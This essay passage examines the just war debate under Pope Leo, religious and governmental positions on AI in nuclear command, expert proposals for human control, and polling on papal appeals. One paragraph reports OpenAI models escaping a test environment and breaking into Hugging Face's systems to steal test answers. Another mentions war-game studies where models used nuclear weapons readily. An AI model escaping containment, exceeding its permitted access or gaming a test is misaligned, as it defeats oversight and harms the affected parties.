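Others welcomed a bigger change. Cusimano Love calls just war the minority position in the Church, behind a "just peace" tradition that focuses on preventing and ending conflicts. She counts 67 uses of "peace" in the encyclical and one of "just war". In *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, Cardinal Robert McElroy praises progress towards moving just war out of the centre of Catholic teaching.

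Defenders of the theory asked what would replace it. Word on Fire, an American Catholic media organisation, says the main candidates are the views of utilitarians, who approve whatever achieves the goal most efficiently, and "realists", who deny that ethics applies to war at all. It argues that either would leave civilians worse off. It also complains that Leo blurs the difference between attacker and defender when he says that Jesus rejects the prayers of those who wage war, since Ukrainians and Russians are both waging one. John Rist, an authority on Augustine, warns in National Catholic Register's *From Augustine to Auschwitz* that abandoning the doctrine risks moral confusion and passivity towards aggressors. The commentator Robert Maginnis (2026) argues that Augustine's framework made war harder to justify, and that diplomacy cannot keep pace with AI.

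Misuse is a poor reason to drop a rule. Winright quotes the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's observation that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. The defenders are also right that Leo depends on the theory when he discusses AI. Military lawyers already work with distinction and proportionality, so a demand that software respect these principles gives those who must carry it out, such as targeting officers, guidance that a demand for dialogue and forgiveness does not.

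The dispute is also about which wars are permissible. Self-defence "in the strictest sense" would not obviously cover a country that sends troops to stop a genocide somewhere else, which older teaching allowed. John Paul II said in 2000 that when everything else has failed, it can be obligatory to disarm an aggressor who threatens a civilian population. Silvano Tomasi, who later spoke at the Chicago assembly, said much the same about Islamic State in 2014. "Strictest" is the wrong word if Leo did not mean to exclude such interventions. If he did, he has changed the teaching, and Reichberg's example of Rwanda counts against his position.

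The Church has not settled the matter. Peterson reports in *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo’s consistory* that the pope's remark about just war theory was among the most closely watched topics when 178 cardinals met at the Vatican on 26 and 27 June, and that one participant insisted the theory was meant to constrain war. In October, Hunter (2026) took the pope's side in *7 reasons to consider moving on from Just War Theory*. Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?*, still treated the question as open in November.

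### Where other religious leaders agree and disagree

Even the Vatican's own texts differ in emphasis. In *Antiqua et nova* the two departments repeated Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which he had also put to G7 leaders in 2024. They took seriously some AI researchers' fear that such technology could threaten humanity's survival, but considered malicious people a more immediate danger than the machines. Leo gave the subject more authority by putting it in an encyclical, but a government could accept his three requirements of human control, traceable decisions and an international framework without agreeing to ban a whole class of weapons. The US bishops' conference keeps to his stricter language on judgement in its summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), which calls moral judgement in war "an exclusively human domain".

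Religious leaders had campaigned together on autonomous weapons long before Leo's election. In 2014 the Catholic movement Pax Christi and the Dutch peace organisation PAX published an interfaith declaration in favour of a ban, whose signatories included the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu. The signatories called robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life. The idea that a machine should not decide to kill is the easiest for religions to share, because each can give its own reason for it.

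A broader group met in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with Religions for Peace Japan, a Muslim forum from Abu Dhabi and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. Leaders from Buddhism, Hinduism, Sikhism and other religions signed a pledge called the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft and IBM had already signed it, and Jewish and Muslim representatives had joined the year before. In a message to the meeting, Pope Francis asked participants to tell the world that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

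Signing the Rome Call in Hiroshima linked AI to the atomic bomb, though the text itself does not make that connection. It sets out general principles such as accountability, impartiality and privacy, and bans no weapons. Leaders who signed it in Hiroshima therefore endorsed much less than Francis requested there.

The Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai has one of the longest records of opposing nuclear weapons. In a 1957 speech to young members, its second president, Josei Toda, denounced them as a threat to humanity's right to live and said that anyone who used them should face the death penalty. The movement's international body now also campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. Soka Gakkai's members believe in the dignity of every life but not in a creator God, which is further evidence that the dignity argument does not require belief in one. They do not speak for all Buddhists, and some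 monks in Myanmar and Sri Lanka have given their blessing to their countries' armies.

Jewish law allows, and can oblige, people to kill a "pursuer" who is about to commit murder. But the Talmud adds that a rescuer who can stop the pursuer by wounding him must not kill him. Someone therefore has to judge on the spot how much force is enough, and a weapon that can only kill or hold its fire would not meet that condition. On nuclear war, Immanuel Jakobovits, later Britain's chief rabbi, argued in the early 1960s that self-defence cannot justify a war likely to destroy both sides, though other rabbis disagreed.

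Muslim authorities disagree about nuclear weapons. As Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei declared that Islam forbids them, though many Western governments doubted that his declaration restrained the country's nuclear programme. Clerics in Pakistan have defended their country's nuclear arsenal with a Quranic verse that tells believers to prepare whatever force they can against their enemies. But Pakistan agrees with campaigners on autonomous weapons, and its diplomats were among the first to ask for a ban.

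American evangelicals have defended just war theory, which Leo calls outdated. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signatories said that love of neighbour and just war principles should govern AI in warfare, and that the technology might protect non-combatants. They also required human oversight or review of any lethal action, and said that people cannot delegate moral blame to a machine. This is close to Leo's rule on human control, though the signatories were much more hopeful about military AI. Their rule is also weaker, because an officer can "review" a strike after it has happened.

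The Russian Orthodox Church is the clearest exception on nuclear weapons. Cusimano Love mentions in passing that it blesses the bombs behind Russia's deterrent, and priests have sprinkled missiles with holy water. The Soviet Union developed its first nuclear weapons in Sarov, a closed town on the site of a famous monastery. In 2023 Patriarch Kirill said that Russian scientists had created them there through divine providence and under the protection of Saint Seraphim of Sarov, and that these weapons had kept Russia free. The church is not unanimous, and in 2020 one of its commissions proposed that priests should bless soldiers but stop blessing weapons of mass destruction. But a Russian official can still quote Kirill in reply to the pope's case against deterrence.

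## What technical experts supply and what public figures add

Most nuclear-armed governments say they agree with the coalitions that a human must decide on any nuclear launch. Before the Rome participants wrote that an automated system should never make the final decision, five of the nine nuclear-armed states had made similar promises, and three of the five had promised more. It is still unsettled how far software may sort warnings, plan attacks and advise leaders before a human decides. Few bishops or laureates have the knowledge needed to answer that question.

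### What governments have already promised

The first of these promises came from specialists. Two former American officials, Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, describe its origin in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript. In 2021 an expert commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then suggested at the White House that the government promise never to let AI make such decisions. He recalls that Pentagon officials thought this odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI make them. The promise got into the 2022 review of American nuclear policy partly because those officials had more pressing worries.

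In that sentence the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise the same year. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to interpreting satellite data and briefing the president.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who was then in charge of arms control at the National Security Council, won't call this an agreement, but he counts it as a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting after about two years of American effort. In May 2026 Russia reported that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, and the United States repeated its promise, which also covers informing and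 executing the decision. Kimball quotes all these texts in the notes to his July speech, but nothing from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. He also found that the State Department's 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI contained the three allies' promise, but the current version does not.

The newest promise is the vaguest. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This covers far more than nuclear weapons. Bessent did not mention them, but a nuclear launch is presumably a major operation. An officer who only watches a screen is arguably "involved", and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,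 notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

In a sentence on launch close to the one from 2024, the Rome participants ask for less than the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022. A Cold War false alarm shows what their sentence leaves out. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, concluded the alarm was false and told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a missile.

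Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If software had done his job and passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision, so the Soviet Union would have complied fully with the Rome sentence. Vaddi thinks such episodes are much less likely now, because nuclear-armed states have built systems that leave no one person in Petrov's position. That is a reason to ask which parts of those systems a government may hand to an AI model.

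### One demand in three documents

Kimball presented several measures to the Rome assembly on 14 July, two days before the participants adopted their text. Nikita Gryazin set out others on 27 July in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Their proposals are specific enough to suggest treaty language, though neither man drafted any.

| Source | Measure | What negotiators could write | What another state could verify |
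|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | No automated system makes the final launch decision | A one-line ban and a definition of "automated system" | Almost nothing, since a state can display its procedures but cannot prove that it has no hidden system |
| Kimball | Physical separation of AI warning software from launch authority | No data link of any kind between computers that run the software and computers that authorise or send launch orders | The wiring, but only if inspectors could enter some of the most secret sites a state has |
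| Kimball | No AI choice of nuclear targets | A ban on AI-assisted software for choosing targets, before or during a war | Almost nothing, since planners could run the software on any computer |
| Kimball | Regular reports to a standing group of government experts | A fixed list of questions and a yearly deadline | Whether a state answered, though not whether it told the truth |
| Gryazin | Hotlines that also cover AI incidents | Named offices, a test schedule and a list of incidents to report | Whether the line works, because both sides take part in every test |
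| Gryazin | Advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems | A minimum size of exercise and a number of days' notice | Whether a state held a large exercise unannounced, though not how autonomous its drones were |
| Gryazin | Repeated fail-safe reviews | An interval, and an extra review after any major software change | Dates and published summaries, though not thoroughness |

The declaration includes none of Kimball's three measures in the table, although he had presented them to the people who adopted it. It does include the fail-safe reviews, which Gryazin said states should repeat as the technology changes. He also listed what to test: whether somebody could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether a named person remains responsible, and whether humans can still interrupt the process.

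Physical separation is the clearest of the proposals. A model would read sensor data on one network and show its assessment on a screen. If the president gave an order, officers would enter it on a second network with no connection to the first. A faulty or hijacked model could then produce a false warning but could not start a launch. It could still mislead the officer reading the screen, who could pass the mistake on to the president. Even with perfectly separated networks, the software used by the president with eight minutes to decide could have discarded the radar returns and dropped a fifth response. Kimball's ban on AI in targeting addresses the missing response, but nothing on his list would restore the radar returns.

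The measures that are easiest to verify do the least to restrict software. A hotline between two capitals is simple to test, but leaves both governments free to use AI wherever they like. Kimball also proposes that the five oldest nuclear powers freeze their numbers of missile launchers and bombers. By his figures, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 launchers each and China has about 550, including empty silos. A freeze would be far easier to verify than limits on software, because satellites can count most of the launchers but can't detect which program ranked a list of targets.

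A rule that foreigners can't verify may still change what a government does, because its own engineers are the first to apply it. "No data link", unlike "no reckless integration", is an instruction a contractor can build to and a military inspector can check. But a government that wants to cheat will overrule its engineers. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. In September, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) added independent audits to Kimball's list without saying who the auditors would be. Nuclear-armed states are very unlikely to admit foreign auditors, but a legislature could send its own.

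Gryazin accepts these limits. He wants governments to start with steps that do not require them to reveal how their nuclear systems work, while treaty talks proceed separately. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange information about their armies and announce large manoeuvres. In a related step, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected a first meeting by November. However, occasional meetings between officials cannot replace a duty officer who can be reached by telephone at any hour.

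Gryazin is most useful on what the 2024 pledge left undefined. He writes that leaders must, at a minimum, know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to ignore it. These requirements come closer to a working definition of meaningful human control than anything in the declaration. A negotiator could turn the first into a rule that AI-produced assessments be labelled, and the second into a right to see the underlying data. The third depends on how soon a state plans to retaliate.

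### Where the experts disagree

Technical experts disagree about what limits to set. McGuire calls the demand for "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be a great help in early warning, and would reserve only the first decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Vaddi points out that faster detection could give a president a few more minutes. He can also imagine software that tracks which targets other weapons have already destroyed during a nuclear war, which Kimball would prohibit.

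They disagree partly about whether anyone can know in advance that such software works. The argument for using AI in warning systems is that it might detect a real attack sooner and make fewer mistakes than tired people. Shanahan replies that no simulation can reproduce the whole command system during a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are crucial but insufficient. He concludes that there may be no better case for precaution. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that when a neural network is wrong, its operators may lack both the time and the information to challenge it.

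Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm in one minute out of every million, or about once every two years. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong in the same minute about once in two million years. But if one model interprets both sets of data, and whatever makes it misread the satellite data also makes it misread the radar data, the interval falls back towards two years. This suggests a rule that would satisfy both McGuire and Shanahan better than "reckless" does: governments may use AI on either set of data, but never the same model on both. Thinking of such a rule requires knowing both how models fail and how a warning centre works.

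Experts were already working on rules like this before the Rome assembly. Sofia Guerra, then a policy fellow, argued in 2024 for writing human oversight into nuclear command policy for the United States and China (Guerra, in *Modernizing Arms Control*). The organisations that employ Kimball and Gryazin are also partners in a project with a laboratory at Berkeley to produce a menu of specific options. According to the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks*, the project answers a call from Carnegie Corporation of New York, the foundation whose logo is on the Chicago assembly's website. The partnership means that Kimball and Gryazin's agreement should not count as two independent opinions, and that the specialists did not need laureates to tell them what to study.

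### What public figures bring

Experts often quote public figures for moral arguments they could make themselves. In a speech mostly about software and command systems, Kimball quoted Pope Leo's judgment that it is "erroneous" to believe deterrence is indispensable. Arms control specialists have made the same argument for decades, but by quoting Leo, Kimball showed an audience that included cardinals that their own Church agreed with him. In September he used the laureates in the same way, citing the Rome appeal by "a prestigious group" before listing his own, more detailed proposals.

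Expert bodies can also bring rivals together. Pugwash did so throughout the Cold War, and the five oldest nuclear powers already have their own forum, which Gryazin wants them to use for AI. The assembly offered a wider mix of people. Its panel on AI in nuclear weapons included Kimball, an OpenAI employee, the physics laureate Andre Geim, and Oleksandra Matviichuk, whose Ukrainian human rights organisation shared the 2022 peace prize. It also included Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, but he works for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and could not speak for the Chinese government. A specialist who needs a private answer from a Chinese official would do better at a smaller meeting that the official attends.

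For people who distrust the United States, the Vatican is a better host than a university in Chicago. Its neutrality has limits, since the Holy See has long recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing. But a think tank could not replace it just by meeting near Rome, because a government that attends a Vatican meeting is accepting an invitation from another participant in diplomacy rather than a lobby group.

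Freedom from commercial interest is the least distinctive thing that public figures add. Like a bishop, the Arms Control Association has no AI shares to protect. Public figures do have this advantage over AI scientists who work for companies. The Church may have non-commercial interests, however. Oliver Meier, also of the European Leadership Network, suspects that Leo's plea for dialogue partly reflects a wish for a seat when governments negotiate the rules.

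No expert body could match the Church's access to congregations. A pope can ask priests on every continent to raise a subject on the same Sunday, while Kimball's association publishes a magazine for people who already follow arms control. An expert body could supply the independence and the contact between rivals by itself, and could find words for the moral case, but it could only partly match the Vatican's hospitality. All of these contributions help a demand reach people, but they don't help a negotiator decide what to demand.

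Gryazin considers the Chicago assembly's proposals on human control and decision time more specific than those of the Rome assembly. In *Remember Your Humanity*, Rabia Akhtar, a scholar of South Asian security, called the Chicago proposals "pragmatic firebreaks" and urged readers to treat the declaration as a roadmap, not a symbolic plea. The Chicago meeting had about three nuclear experts for every laureate, while participants in the Rome meeting came from many more fields. Two meetings are weak evidence that specialists make proposals more precise, and the organisers had also changed the subject between them. Still, it would not be surprising if a group with fewer specialists in a subject wrote less precisely about it.

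### Judging outside one's field

The historian Richard Pipes told the doctors of the 1980s that they had no competence in nuclear strategy. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has since developed this kind of objection more carefully in *Epistemic Trespassing*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Mind*. He defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear tests, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and rejected it.

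Ballantyne argues that an outsider may lack the evidence that specialists have or the skill to assess it. Outsiders may not notice what they lack, because noticing takes some of the same knowledge. Success in another field makes this worse, because it gets people used to being right. He recommends that outsiders who pass judgment become much less confident, unless they can show that their skills transfer.

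David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, estimates the annual risk of nuclear war at two per cent. His skill with probabilities is relevant, but winning the prize gave him no evidence about how leaders behave in a crisis, so his estimate deserves no more weight than another well-read person's guess.

The usual reply is that nuclear weapons raise moral questions, which people need no credentials to discuss. This is true of some of the Rome text. A radar engineer knows no better than a nurse whether a human being should be accountable for a decision that could kill millions. By the same reasoning, a chemistry laureate has no special authority on this question. Bishops and philosophers have at least studied the ethics of war, though they disagree despite their long training.

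The reply does not extend to the treaty the participants proposed. Calling an act "reckless" involves a factual judgement as well as a moral one. A surgeon, for example, is reckless only if the operation is dangerous and she knows it or ought to. To call a use of AI in a warning centre reckless, one must therefore estimate how often the software will fail and what would happen next. A coalition can decide on moral grounds that nobody may gamble with millions of lives, but still need an engineer to identify which systems pose that risk.

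Specialists also speak on questions outside their expertise. Vaddi admits that he cannot keep up with McGuire on what AI can do for his own area, and says the same is true of many people in nuclear policy. A general who declares deterrence morally acceptable is also speaking outside his expertise. Ballantyne calls a question hybrid when no single field has everything needed to answer it, and questions about AI in nuclear command are a clear example.

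Evaluating recent war-game research takes knowledge of both war games and AI. McGuire cites studies in which AI models used nuclear weapons much more readily than people do. Vaddi replies that it depends on the game, because some designers want nuclear use to happen so they can study what follows. A reader commenting below the transcript objected that one study had used some of the companies' cheaper models. A laureate who repeated the studies' main finding at a press conference would probably have raised neither objection.

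### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI scientists can repair part of this weakness by speaking for themselves, as many did in "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal eventually signed by more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders. It came out on 28 July 2026 (Clarke says the 29th), less than two weeks after the Rome signing. The signatories wanted Washington's help with tools for setting the pace of AI development because they feared that AI, once it automates its own research, might advance faster than people can understand or control it.

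The signatories have the technical knowledge that most of the Rome participants lacked. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a list copied from the website that day. It has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. A recruiter, an account executive and a content producer are also on the list, so "AI developers" is a loose description. Nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes an estimate that about one in ten Anthropic employees signed, compared with one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google.

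Both groups want a coordinated way to slow AI down. The Rome participants asked governments, companies and international organisations for this, and also wanted developers to accept liability. The company staff made only one request, to the US government. They asked nothing of their employers and did not mention nuclear weapons. The Rome text is therefore broader and more demanding, but the staff statement is easier to act on because a single official in Washington could start work on it.

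An event between the two appeals probably did more than the first appeal to prompt the second. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a security test. Nolan reports widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. Gryazin, writing before the staff statement appeared, said the episode shows why assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a model could get into nuclear command systems.

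Signatories did not necessarily agree with everything they signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they left on the website. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

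Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the statement "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the danger is greater than the statement suggests, but thought that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded version.

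### When company staff help and when they don't

Meier argues in the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026) that nobody should count on the companies. He criticises the reply that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave to the Pope when the Vatican presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in May. Olah said that incentives such as money and geopolitics sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside those incentives must insist on it. Meier considers this an evasion. He also notes that Olah did not mention war, although Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over human control and, Meier says, had still supported the American war against Iran.

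A seven-minute speech is weak evidence of anyone's motives, and Meier concedes that Olah had little time. Two months later Olah signed "Pacing the Frontier". One could read this as an answer to Meier, since a company founder was asking a government to act, or as Olah repeating his earlier approach, since he was again asking somebody else to act.

Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the staff statement, is impatient with talk of ulterior motives. He writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still have a conflict of interest. An employee can find it easier to support a rule that would slow every company equally than one that would make her own company pay damages. The staff asked for something like the first rule and did not include the second in their statement.

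OpenAI's record that month shows why outsiders should look at everything a company supports. It endorsed the staff statement, but it also joined a letter defending models that anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organised that letter and 235 companies signed it. The two positions are compatible in principle, but once thousands of people have copied a model, no international body can easily slow down what they do with it.

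Company staff help most when they report facts that outsiders could not have found and that embarrass their employer. OpenAI's account of its escaped models is an example, and Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, could check part of it. Staff are least helpful on what rules their employer should follow. Their objections may also be temporary. McGuire describes Anthropic's position on fully autonomous weapons as a judgment that the technology isn't ready. A better model could reverse that judgment, but Leo's objection would remain.

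Researchers at universities and government laboratories can also explain some of the ways models fail, and they have less at stake than company staff. However, they seldom have access to the newest models.

A coalition can therefore use company staff as witnesses without letting them settle every clause. Similarly, industry representatives on American drug regulators' advisory committees may speak but not vote. Clarke does not say whether any of the company specialists in Rome worked on the clause that would make their employers liable.

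## Whether these appeals change public opinion

Coalitions recruit public figures partly because arms control experts have trouble reaching voters. A famous signatory might change voters' minds in several ways. Someone who has never thought about the software in missile warning centres might read about it because the pope brought it up. She may then accept the warning because she trusts the pope. Or she may take it as a sign of what people like her, such as other Catholics or other Republicans, now think, and adjust her own view to match.

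Researchers measure attention by asking people whether they have heard of an appeal. To test trust, they show randomly chosen groups the same message from different speakers, or from no speaker, and compare the answers. To test group influence, they tell some participants what people like them believe. Surveys before and after a real appeal are more realistic than experiments, but other events in the same months can also change the answers. No published experiment seems to have tested a warning about military AI from a laureate or a member of the clergy, so the best evidence comes from studies of nuclear weapons, climate change and an American election.

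### The bishops' letter and arms spending

When the American Catholic bishops published their letter against the arms race in May 1983, the General Social Survey already included a question about spending on "the military, armaments and defense" nearly every year. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, used the answers to argue that the letter had worked, reporting a 20 per cent increase in Catholic opposition to weapons spending.

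Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, agreed that Catholics had turned sharply against military spending, but found that the change did not last. In 1985 Catholics were only 5 per cent more likely than Protestants to tell Gallup that the country spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter. Some of his other findings make it more likely that the letter caused the temporary change. Catholics' views on other kinds of spending stayed much the same, so they were not just becoming more liberal. The letter was also most popular with the Catholics most attached to their church, even though devout Catholics had historically been more nationalistic than other Catholics.

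The size of the change is less certain. In 1984 the survey's designers tried out new wording, so only about a third of participants got the original question. The others were asked about "national defense" or "strengthening national defense". The sample was roughly 1,500 people, about a quarter of them Catholic, so only some 120 Catholics answered the original question. A percentage from a group that small can easily be off by nine points in either direction. Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only with the original wording, and concluded that the two groups did not really differ. Wald replies that the original question is the best of the three because it is the most specific. None of the three questions mentioned nuclear weapons, the bishops' main target.

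Four years after the bishops' letter came out, fewer than a third of Catholics said they were familiar with it. Writing in U.S. Catholic, the journalist Jim Castelli calls this figure misleading because publicity had peaked in 1983, when a University of Notre Dame survey found 92 per cent of Catholics in favour of a nuclear freeze. But that survey covered registered parishioners, who are closer to the Church than the average Catholic. Gallup put Catholic support for the freeze at 70 to 84 per cent between 1982 and 1984, a period that began before the letter appeared. On the freeze, at least, the bishops were mostly telling Catholics what they already believed.

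Many priests did not pass on the letter's message. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 per cent of parishioners learned of the letter from the pulpit. In a 1989 survey that Wald cites, 28 per cent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70 per cent had heard guidance on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. A pope can reach congregations through the Church only if parish priests cooperate.

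Wald also mentions two studies, one of them an experiment, suggesting that people accepted the letter's arguments about as readily when they didn't know bishops had written it as when they did. If so, the letter worked through publicity and argument, and the bishops' authority added little.

### Arguments against the Nuclear Ban Treaty

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) used an August 2019 survey of 1,219 Americans to test how arguments against disarmament affect support for it. Participants said whether the United States should join the nuclear ban treaty. Four groups first read a message opposing the treaty, and a control group did not. Three of the messages gave the US government's arguments, and the fourth told participants that people like them opposed the treaty.

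Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and reproduced the results.

| Message | Change in support for joining, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly enforced and hard to verify | −19.1 | 4.5 |
| The country needs its weapons as protection from other nuclear powers | −17.0 | 4.5 |
| People like you oppose it | −10.4 | 4.5 |
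| The treaty would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | 4.4 |

Each true effect probably lies within two standard errors of its estimate. The argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty may therefore have had no effect, although Daarstad and colleagues describe all four effects as significant. The 9-point difference between the top message and the one about "people like you" could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that arguments persuade people more than group pressure does. Women started out more favourable to the treaty than men, at 72 per cent against 58, and every message moved them further.

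All four messages argued against the treaty, so the experiment shows that support can fall quickly, but not that a laureate or a bishop would raise it. Participants' dislike of nuclear weapons hardly changed, whichever message they read. People may therefore agree with campaigners about the danger and still stop supporting the remedy as soon as an official criticises it. The most damaging criticism, that nobody could verify or enforce the treaty, applies at least as well to the ban on "reckless integration" that the Rome participants proposed.

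In Japan the same kinds of message had no measurable effect. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people and found that 75 per cent of the control group wanted Japan to join the treaty. Support was between 72 and 75 per cent in the groups that read objections. In the group message, the researchers told participants that 74 per cent of people who had given the same answers as them to other questions were against the treaty. The researchers had invented this claim and told participants so afterwards.

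Baron and colleagues think Japan's history as the target of the atomic bombings explains this resistance. The timing may have added to it, since they ran the survey from 9 to 12 August, starting on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when Japanese news media cover the survivors more than at almost any other time. Either way, people with settled views are hard to persuade. Most people have probably never formed a view on AI in nuclear command, so a coalition can win them over more easily, but its opponents can win them back as easily.

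Both surveys recorded opinions minutes after participants had read a single argument. Outside a survey, people forget arguments, hear opposing ones and talk to their families. Both surveys also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2023) raises the question of how the effects compare now that Moscow has repeatedly made nuclear threats.

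### What Francis's climate encyclical did

On 18 June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical in which he cited the scientific consensus on climate change and called action a moral duty. It is the closest well-studied precedent for *Magnifica Humanitas*, because in both a pope addressed everybody on a technical subject. Several teams of American researchers surveyed people around the time of its release and reached quite different conclusions.

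*The Francis Effect* (Maibach et al., George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2015) has the most favourable results. It surveyed the same 900 or so people in early spring and again in October, after Pope Francis had visited the United States. National Catholic Reporter says the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening rose from 62 to 66 per cent, and the share of Catholics from 64 to 74 per cent. It also says the share of Catholics who expected global warming to harm the world's poor, one of Francis's main themes, rose by 20 points to 62 per cent.

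About a third of Catholics said Francis had influenced their views on global warming. Most of them said "a little", and only 6 per cent of all Catholics said "a lot", according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015). Just 4 per cent of Catholics thought their views had changed in the past year. An influence can strengthen a view without changing it, but 4 per cent is hard to reconcile with a 10-point rise in belief, so people seem to be unreliable judges of whether they have been persuaded.

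As in the 1980s, the message spread mainly outside church. Among Catholics, 56 per cent had heard about the pope's views from news reports, and 18 per cent had heard them discussed at least a little in church.

Maibach and colleagues had no comparison group of people who had not heard the pope's appeal, and other events that year could have had the same effect. A University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College poll of 911 adults in September also found that belief in global warming was rising. The pollsters, writing for Brookings, attributed part of the rise to severe droughts. Fifteen per cent of respondents said the encyclical had made them more convinced that warming was real and required action, and 3 per cent said it had made them less convinced. Barry Rabe, one of the pollsters, told National Catholic Reporter that references to other public figures, such as the former vice president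 Al Gore, had moved opinion very little in either direction.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) found no such general gain in a telephone survey of 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 others in the two weeks after it. People who had heard of the encyclical were, on average, no more concerned about climate change than those who had not. Having heard of it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics had to choose between their pope and their political allies, and those who knew about the encyclical rated Francis less credible on climate than those who did not.

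These effects were small. Li and colleagues report that awareness of the encyclical strengthened the link between politics and concern by about 0.1 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers differ), when the link itself was about 0.3.

It is also unclear whether hearing of the encyclical polarised people, because those with strong views on climate change follow news about it and so were more likely to have heard of the encyclical. Li and colleagues checked this with 602 people they had interviewed before and after the release. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised on climate change, but with so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. The pope's credibility, however, again rose or fell depending on people's politics.

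A second team used the same 602 interviews. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017), Asheley Landrum and colleagues report that the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. They did find an indirect effect, in which liberals who knew of the encyclical came to see Francis as more credible, and people who found him credible were more concerned about the climate. Landrum's summary was that "the Pope excited his base". The relationship between his credibility and people's concern is only a correlation, and people who already worry about the climate may find a pope credible because he agrees with them.

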